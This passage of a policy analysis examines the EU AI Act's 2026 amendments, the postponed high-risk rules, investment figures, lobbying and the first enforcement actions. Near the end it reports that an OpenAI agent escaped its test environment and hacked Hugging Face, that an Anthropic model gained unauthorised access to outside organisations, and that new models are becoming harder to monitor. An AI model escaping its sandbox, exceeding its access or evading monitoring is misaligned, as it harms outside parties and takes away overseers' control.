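Some of the remedies would add rules. A small company that builds a high-risk system on someone else's general-purpose model can't force the developer to hand over the information it needs to comply, so Hacker and colleagues would oblige the developer to cooperate. They would also restrict police use of facial recognition on recorded footage, which the act leaves largely to national law. Other remedies would move most regulated products out of the act's direct reach, but any sector whose own law the EU hadn't updated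 by August 2028 would come back under the act. They proposed applying the high-risk rules a year late and enforcing them a year after that.

The sample is small, and the German AI Association, which supported the work, has an interest in the result. The act is also hard to separate from the overlaps. If a bank already does 90% of what the act requires, the act is one of the layers causing the trouble. Even so, the interviews suggest a way to distinguish simplification from weaker protection, which Csernatoni's paper lacks. Removing a duplicate check doesn't weaken public protection if the remaining check is as good. This test won't settle every case. Hacker and colleagues recommended wider use of sensitive data to counter bias, and EDRi considers that provision a threat to privacy.

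Laura Caroli was a lead negotiator on the act and policy adviser to Brando Benifei, one of the two members who steered it through Parliament, according to Bracy, in *Former AI Act negotiator Laura Caroli on the proposed EU Digital Omnibus*. On the day the Commission published its proposal, Caroli (2025), in *First thoughts on the Digital Omnibus*, argued that the debate put too much blame on late standards. Standards are voluntary, because a company can prove compliance in other ways, but the law can't work without national authorities to enforce it. She therefore argued that governments that were slow to appoint these authorities had done more than late standards to make a delay necessary.

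She also thought the Commission had chosen a risky procedure. It could have changed the dates in a short separate law, which might have passed within a couple of months. Instead it put the delay in the same bill as disputed changes, so disagreement over any of them could have held up the bill past the old deadline, as nearly happened. She warned that tying the start date to the completion of the standards would give companies a reason to delay them. Parliament and the Council removed that incentive by fixing the dates.

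Caroli doubted that most of the amendments would save companies much work, which fits Csernatoni's view that deregulation gives up safeguards for little gain. By May 2026 Caroli was calmer. In *What the EU AI Omnibus Deal Changes for the AI Act*, Caroli (2026) called the deal "a qualified success" that left the core requirements largely intact. Parliament had wanted to exempt all twelve regulated product sectors, but only machinery was exempted. As a former negotiator, she may be inclined to think the act survived, but the text supports her on this point.

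Caroli also gives a different account of where the pressure came from. Csernatoni interpreted the decision to drop the liability directive as a signal to Washington. In the fight over industrial AI, Caroli describes relentless pressure from industry and personal lobbying by the German chancellor, Friedrich Merz. Industry's advocates then won French and Italian support for Germany's position. Caroli expects the separate omnibus on data law to matter more, because it would make training AI on personal data easier.

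### Youngs on the role of citizens

Csernatoni's colleague Richard Youngs, a senior fellow at Carnegie Europe who works on democracy, questions an assumption that runs through her paper. In *Rethinking EU Digital Policies*, published four weeks after hers, Youngs (2025) observes that the European debate is mostly about how strict the rules should be. Opponents of deregulation tend to treat rules as the democratic part of technology policy. Youngs accepts that the EU needs strict rules, but considers this focus on rules "a relatively narrow and indirect prism on democracy", because rules can strengthen governments against companies without giving citizens more power over governments.

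Youngs makes the same point about technological sovereignty. A European technology giant would not necessarily behave more democratically than an American one, and a government with poor democratic standards can misuse a public system as well as a private one. EuroStack, which Csernatoni supports, offers civil society a place in a "strategic dialogue" but no firm means of holding anyone to account. Youngs therefore wants "tech citizenship" alongside sovereignty, with citizens helping to decide what technology is for.

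He wants the EU to fund online deliberation, tools for tracking politicians' records, and digital support for protest and civic movements. His model is Taiwan, where the Sunflower protest movement led to vTaiwan, a platform where citizens debate policy. He would not be satisfied if the Commission just consulted campaigners more often, as many of them propose, because established organisations are no substitute for open public argument.

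Csernatoni and her colleague Youngs both fear state surveillance, which she raises in discussing the act's exemption for national security. But she relies on regulators, courts and Parliament to protect the public, while Youngs thinks these institutions have grown too distant from the public. His alternative is less developed than his criticism. He admits that earlier civic technology disappointed its supporters and that few people use the EU's own petition system, and he doesn't explain how citizens would decide technical questions such as when the high-risk rules should start.

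## Where the explanations conflict and what the evidence shows

Some of the disagreements among these analysts are about values, such as how much growth to give up for protection against biased hiring software, and statistics can't settle those. The analysts also disagree about causes. Figures and later events can help there, although some of the figures they quote most often prove little.

### Rules or capital

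Csernatoni mainly blames scarce capital, a fragmented market and reliance on foreign infrastructure for Europe's weakness in AI. Silicon Continent blames EU rules, and Meyers thinks the rules matter less than other factors but still put investors off.

Csernatoni takes most of her figures from the Draghi report. In 2023 the EU attracted $8 billion of venture capital for AI, against $68 billion in the United States and $15 billion in China. Since 2017, 73% of foundation models, the large models that other products are built on, have come from the United States and 15% from China. Only 11% of EU firms used AI, and the EU wants 75% to do so by 2030. She adds that Europe's largest cloud provider has only about 2% of the European market, which three American companies dominate.

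The adoption figure is out of date. In 2025, 20% of EU firms with ten or more employees used AI, up from 8.1% in 2023 and 13.5% in 2024, according to The Sofia Globe's *Eurostat* (2025), which reports data from the EU's statistics agency. Even so, reaching 75% by 2030 would require a rise of 11 percentage points a year, compared with 6.5 in 2025.

Adoption therefore accelerated just after the AI Act entered into force. This shows that the act did not stop firms from using AI, but it shows little else because the high-risk duties had not begun. Adoption also does not measure Europe's ability to build AI. A Spanish firm that subscribes to an American chatbot counts as a user, and its subscription deepens the dependence that worries Csernatoni.

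The differences between countries are more informative. In 2025, 42% of Danish firms used AI but only 5.2% of Romanian firms did, according to The Brussels Times' *One-fifth of EU businesses use AI technologies*. More than a third of firms also used it in Finland and Sweden, but fewer than a tenth did in Poland and Bulgaria. The same EU rules cover all of these countries, so the rules alone can't explain an eightfold gap, though they could still be slowing adoption in every country.

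The timing supports Csernatoni's view on investment. Negotiators agreed on the AI Act only in December 2023, so its duties can't have caused that year's gap in venture capital. Tech Policy Press, a publication on technology policy, makes a similar argument about the whole technology sector, which had fallen behind before the EU regulated it. It adds that the American venture capital firm a16z, the European investor Merantix Capital and the French AI developer Mistral have played down regulation as Europe's main obstacle. Their statements carry some weight because investors and developers would benefit from lighter rules, but they aren't evidence about the entrepreneurs who stayed away.

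A funding gap can't show that rules are harmless, because rules may be one of its causes, as Csernatoni's own remark about Europe's reputation implies. If investors avoid a start-up for fear of regulation, it appears in the statistics only as another start-up without capital. The Commission proposed the act in 2021, so investors had two years to anticipate it before the end of 2023, and they already knew the GDPR.

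A better test would compare different uses of AI. If rules deter much investment, Europe should lag further behind the United States in hiring or medical software than in uses that the AI Act barely touches. Csernatoni doesn't make this comparison, so her figures show a large gap but not how much of it regulation causes.

Her own paper also complicates the argument that Europe needs more capital. She notes that the Chinese developer DeepSeek released a cheap, energy-efficient model in early 2025, and suggests that rivalry and corporate interests, rather than necessity, may be driving America's spending on data centres. If so, Europe may need less money than the comparison with the United States implies. She still expects competition to keep favouring ever larger facilities.

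The EU has begun to spend more on AI. In December 2024 it chose seven groups of countries to build the first "AI factories", which combine supercomputers, data and expertise, at a cost of €2.1 billion to the EU and its members. Two months later Commission President Ursula von der Leyen announced a €50 billion investment initiative for AI and another €8 billion for AI factories. But the EU loosened its rules while raising its spending, so if European AI companies do better by 2030, both sides will be able to claim the credit and the results may not settle the argument.

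Direct evidence on the cost of the rules is also scarce. The most expensive duties have not taken effect, so companies' estimates of the burden, such as N26's, are predictions. Companies will not have actual costs for high-risk systems until after December 2027.

### Why the EU postponed the high-risk rules

Parliament and the Council justified the delay mainly by the missing standards, Caroli put more of the blame on slow national governments, and EDRi and its allies saw the changes as a retreat from fundamental rights. In announcing the deal, Parliament presented the amendment as a way to help companies while keeping the act's main provisions in place. *EU-Parlament und Rat einigen sich auf gelockerte Pflichten für die Industrie* (Glismann and Köver, 2026), published on the German digital-rights site netzpolitik.org, described it as a softening of the act.

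The standards were late. The Commission asked the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC for them in May 2023, seven months before negotiators agreed on the act, so the drafters began work without knowing what the final law would require. The standards bodies missed the April 2025 deadline. In June 2025 the Commission updated its request and set a new deadline of August 2025. They missed that deadline too, according to the European Parliament's research service.

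The first harmonised standard came out in October 2026, after the amendment. According to Ingenieros.es' *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada*, it is EN 18286:2026, which covers the quality management system that providers of high-risk AI must have. The other standards were still in development that month.

On 2 August 2026, when the old rules would have applied, a company selling recruitment software had no harmonised standard to follow. It could have proved compliance another way, but only by working out for itself how accurate or robust its system needed to be. National authorities weren't ready either. By March 2026, seven months after the deadline, only eight of the 27 member states had told the Commission which body would be their single point of contact for enforcement, according to Gao Ya (2026), in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*.

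This is good evidence for some delay but weaker evidence that delay was unavoidable, because the EU treated general-purpose models differently. Providers' duties for those models had applied since August 2025, although the Commission still hadn't requested standards for them by October 2026. The Commission points providers to the code of practice, but following it doesn't give them the legal presumption of compliance that a standard would. The EU could perhaps have used a similar stopgap for high-risk systems. It would have been harder to write, because the code serves a few dozen model developers, whereas high-risk systems range from exam scoring to surgical robots.

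The Commission still appears to expect the rules to apply. In November 2026 it published a draft template for the fundamental rights impact assessment, which requires certain organisations to examine how a high-risk system could affect people before putting it to use. It is taking comments until 15 January 2027, according to Uuk, and the duty begins in December 2027. But if most of the standards are still missing by then, companies will have a precedent for requesting another delay.

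Late standards alone don't explain the permanent changes, because a later date would have solved that problem for machinery. According to *What the Omnibus changed outside the AI Act*, Parliament and the Council gave a different reason in the law's preamble, that applying the AI Act and the machinery regulation together might create overlaps. The interviews by Hacker and colleagues support the complaint about overlaps, but the carve-out is harmless only if machinery law comes to cover the same dangers.

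In *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe’s Workers*, the trade unionists Ståhl and Romani (2026) describe a hypothetical forklift that uses AI to detect an imminent collision and brake. It fails to recognise a worker who steps out from behind some boxes, and it has kept no record that would show whether the sensors or the training data were at fault. The AI Act requires high-risk systems to keep logs, but the Commission has until August 2028 to write comparable requirements for machinery. Ståhl and Romani object that voluntary standards can't guarantee protection in the meantime.

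The AI Act's rules for machinery would not have started until August 2027 in any case, so the "two-year limbo" that Ståhl and Romani describe will add one year to workers' original wait if the Commission meets its deadline. Everyone who relies on AI in other regulated products faces the same delay. Ståhl and Romani also fear that a narrower definition of "safety component" could exclude AI-supported brakes. The definition adopted in 2026 should still include them, because a failed brake endangers people, so that fear concerns future amendments.

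Some of the other permanent changes, such as the lower fines for small mid-caps and the weaker duty to train staff, are not obviously connected to standards. Parliament and the Council chose them to reduce burdens on companies. "Practical necessity" therefore fairly describes much of the postponement, but not the whole law.

### Washington, industry and the missing majority

Csernatoni sees the Commission's decision to drop the AI liability directive as a signal to Washington and technology companies. The rival explanation is that the Commission dropped the directive because there was no majority for it.

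JD Vance's Paris speech can't have caused the decision, because the Commission announced it the same day, in a work programme that officials must have drafted earlier. The wider push for simplification began even earlier. American influence is still possible, because Donald Trump had returned to office three weeks before the Paris summit and the Commission could have foreseen his objections before Vance spoke.

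It is plausible that the directive lacked a majority, since its critics thought it would overlap with many existing laws. Csernatoni writes that Parliament had supported the proposal, so the resistance would have come mainly from national governments in the Council. But the two explanations are compatible, because a government might have opposed the directive because it wanted to avoid a quarrel with Washington, wanted to please its own industry, or thought the text was bad.

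Some members of the European Parliament remained interested in AI liability after the proposal was withdrawn. In autumn 2026 Axel Voss, a German member and an ally of von der Leyen, complained that the Commission had neglected the issue since the start of its term. Other members proposed adding liability provisions to EU law, according to Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*. This fits Csernatoni's complaint that the Commission sidelined Parliament, although it doesn't show that governments would have agreed to the directive.

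On lobbying, Csernatoni cites a 2025 analysis by Corporate Europe Observatory, a campaign group that monitors corporate influence in Brussels. She says it found that a handful of large technology companies had been dictating, behind closed doors, the guidelines on how their AI systems should respect fundamental rights. That would be a serious conflict of interest, but it concerns how companies will apply the act and doesn't show that they persuaded the EU to reopen it.

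The European Ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, who investigates maladministration by EU institutions, shares the concern about secrecy. On 27 November 2026 she asked the Commission to make the development of AI standards more transparent, according to the European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026). Companies with a strong voice in the standards bodies could influence what the rules mean in practice and how soon they can apply. Neither the Ombudswoman's request nor Csernatoni's citation shows that companies deliberately slowed work on the standards.

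The contents of the 2026 law are better evidence of who influenced it. The one product exemption, for machinery, followed lobbying by Friedrich Merz, and European manufacturers had more to gain from it than American software companies. The law left the dates and fines unchanged in the chapter on general-purpose models, which most directly affects American developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic. That chapter would have been an obvious target if Washington had been dictating the changes.

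Parliament's 423 to 57 vote also suggests that the law had broad support inside the EU. The vote doesn't reveal members' motives, and many who voted for it may have worried about American retaliation or believed companies' warnings. But the size of the majority makes it hard to explain the deregulatory turn mainly as foreign pressure on a reluctant Europe.

Geopolitics may matter more to what the EU does next. In September 2026 the New York Times reported, after more than 20 interviews, that von der Leyen and her commissioners had not decided whether to tighten AI regulation. According to Uuk's summary of the article, they feared the economic and geopolitical consequences of acting alone.

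### Influence abroad and the first enforcement

Csernatoni warned that the deregulatory turn might erode the Brussels effect, although she had earlier doubted its strength. There is less evidence on governments than on companies.

On governments, the New York Times concluded that the act, once hailed as a blueprint, had become a cautionary tale. It cited the delay of the high-risk rules, shortages of staff and money, and fears about competitiveness. This fits Csernatoni's warning, but it is a judgement about the act's reputation. Showing that the postponement reduced the EU's influence would require an example of a government that dropped or weakened its own AI law because the EU had hesitated. The staff shortage would have damaged the act's reputation even if the EU had not delayed any rules.

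There is more evidence about companies, because the Commission began enforcing the rules for general-purpose models within weeks of gaining the power. It confirmed on 1 September 2026 that it had sent formal requests for information to more than 30 providers, according to TIC's en la Web's *Bruselas manda sus primeras cartas del AI Act* (2026). One set of questions covered the safety of the most advanced models. Another covered copyright and transparency, and went especially to companies that had avoided voluntary talks or had not published summaries of their training data. A company that gives misleading answers can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover.

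The safety questions followed a series of accidents. In July an OpenAI agent escaped its testing environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, and an Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. Both companies volunteered documents, but the Commission found them insufficient and asked for more information, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), a summary of a Euronews report. In November the Commission followed up by asking how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and what the companies had changed in response. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor.

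Thomas Regnier, a Commission spokesman, told reporters on 11 September that the act was "fully enforced" and that the EU could restrict, withdraw or recall a model (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). The threat of a recall was new, but "fully enforced" was an exaggeration, since the EU had just put off the high-risk rules by a year or more.

It is also uncertain whether the act covers these incidents, because it generally exempts testing before a model's release and the hacks happened during tests. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) identifies this as the main legal question, and the experts in Soares's *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (2026) question how far the Commission's powers reach. The deregulatory turn didn't create the exemption.

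Staffing is another weakness. The AI Office's evaluation unit had 36 people when the enforcement powers began, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). Brando Benifei complained that the EU had learned of the Hugging Face attack from a company's blog post. In November, several civil-society groups and researchers, including the computer scientist Stuart Russell, urged national leaders to enforce the rules fully. They warned that the most demanding duties depend on what companies declare about themselves, and that the EU needs to be able to check facts such as how much computing power a developer used.

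Csernatoni's May 2025 paper predates these events, but its argument can be applied to them. She feared that Europe would lose authority by giving up its rules. In autumn 2026 the EU was questioning the world's leading AI companies under rules that the amendment had left almost untouched, so its leverage over them had survived the deregulatory turn. Her argument fits high-risk systems better, because a foreign maker of hiring software now has less reason to redesign its product for Europe before December 2027. By her reasoning, the EU could also lose credibility without repealing anything if the Commission sends letters to companies that break the rules for general-purpose models but never orders a correction or imposes a fine.

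Companies are already responding to some rules. Gao reports that more than 180 organisations, including OpenAI, have signed the EU's code of practice on marking AI-generated content. OpenAI uses one system to attach a record of where its content came from and another to embed a watermark. This is consistent with a Brussels effect, but it would be stronger evidence if companies introduced such marks worldwide only because of the EU.

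The EU is meanwhile seeking influence through diplomacy. It has backed an initiative by Finland and Norway, signed by 20 other countries, for an international body to monitor AI safety. Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, promised to keep pursuing an international agreement despite American resistance. After the Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November 2026, the EU renewed its push for a global pact, hoping that a weakened Trump would make one more likely. If governments agree on common rules for advanced AI, the summer's hacking incidents will probably have persuaded more of them than the AI Act did, and the delay to Europe's rules on hiring software will have made little difference.
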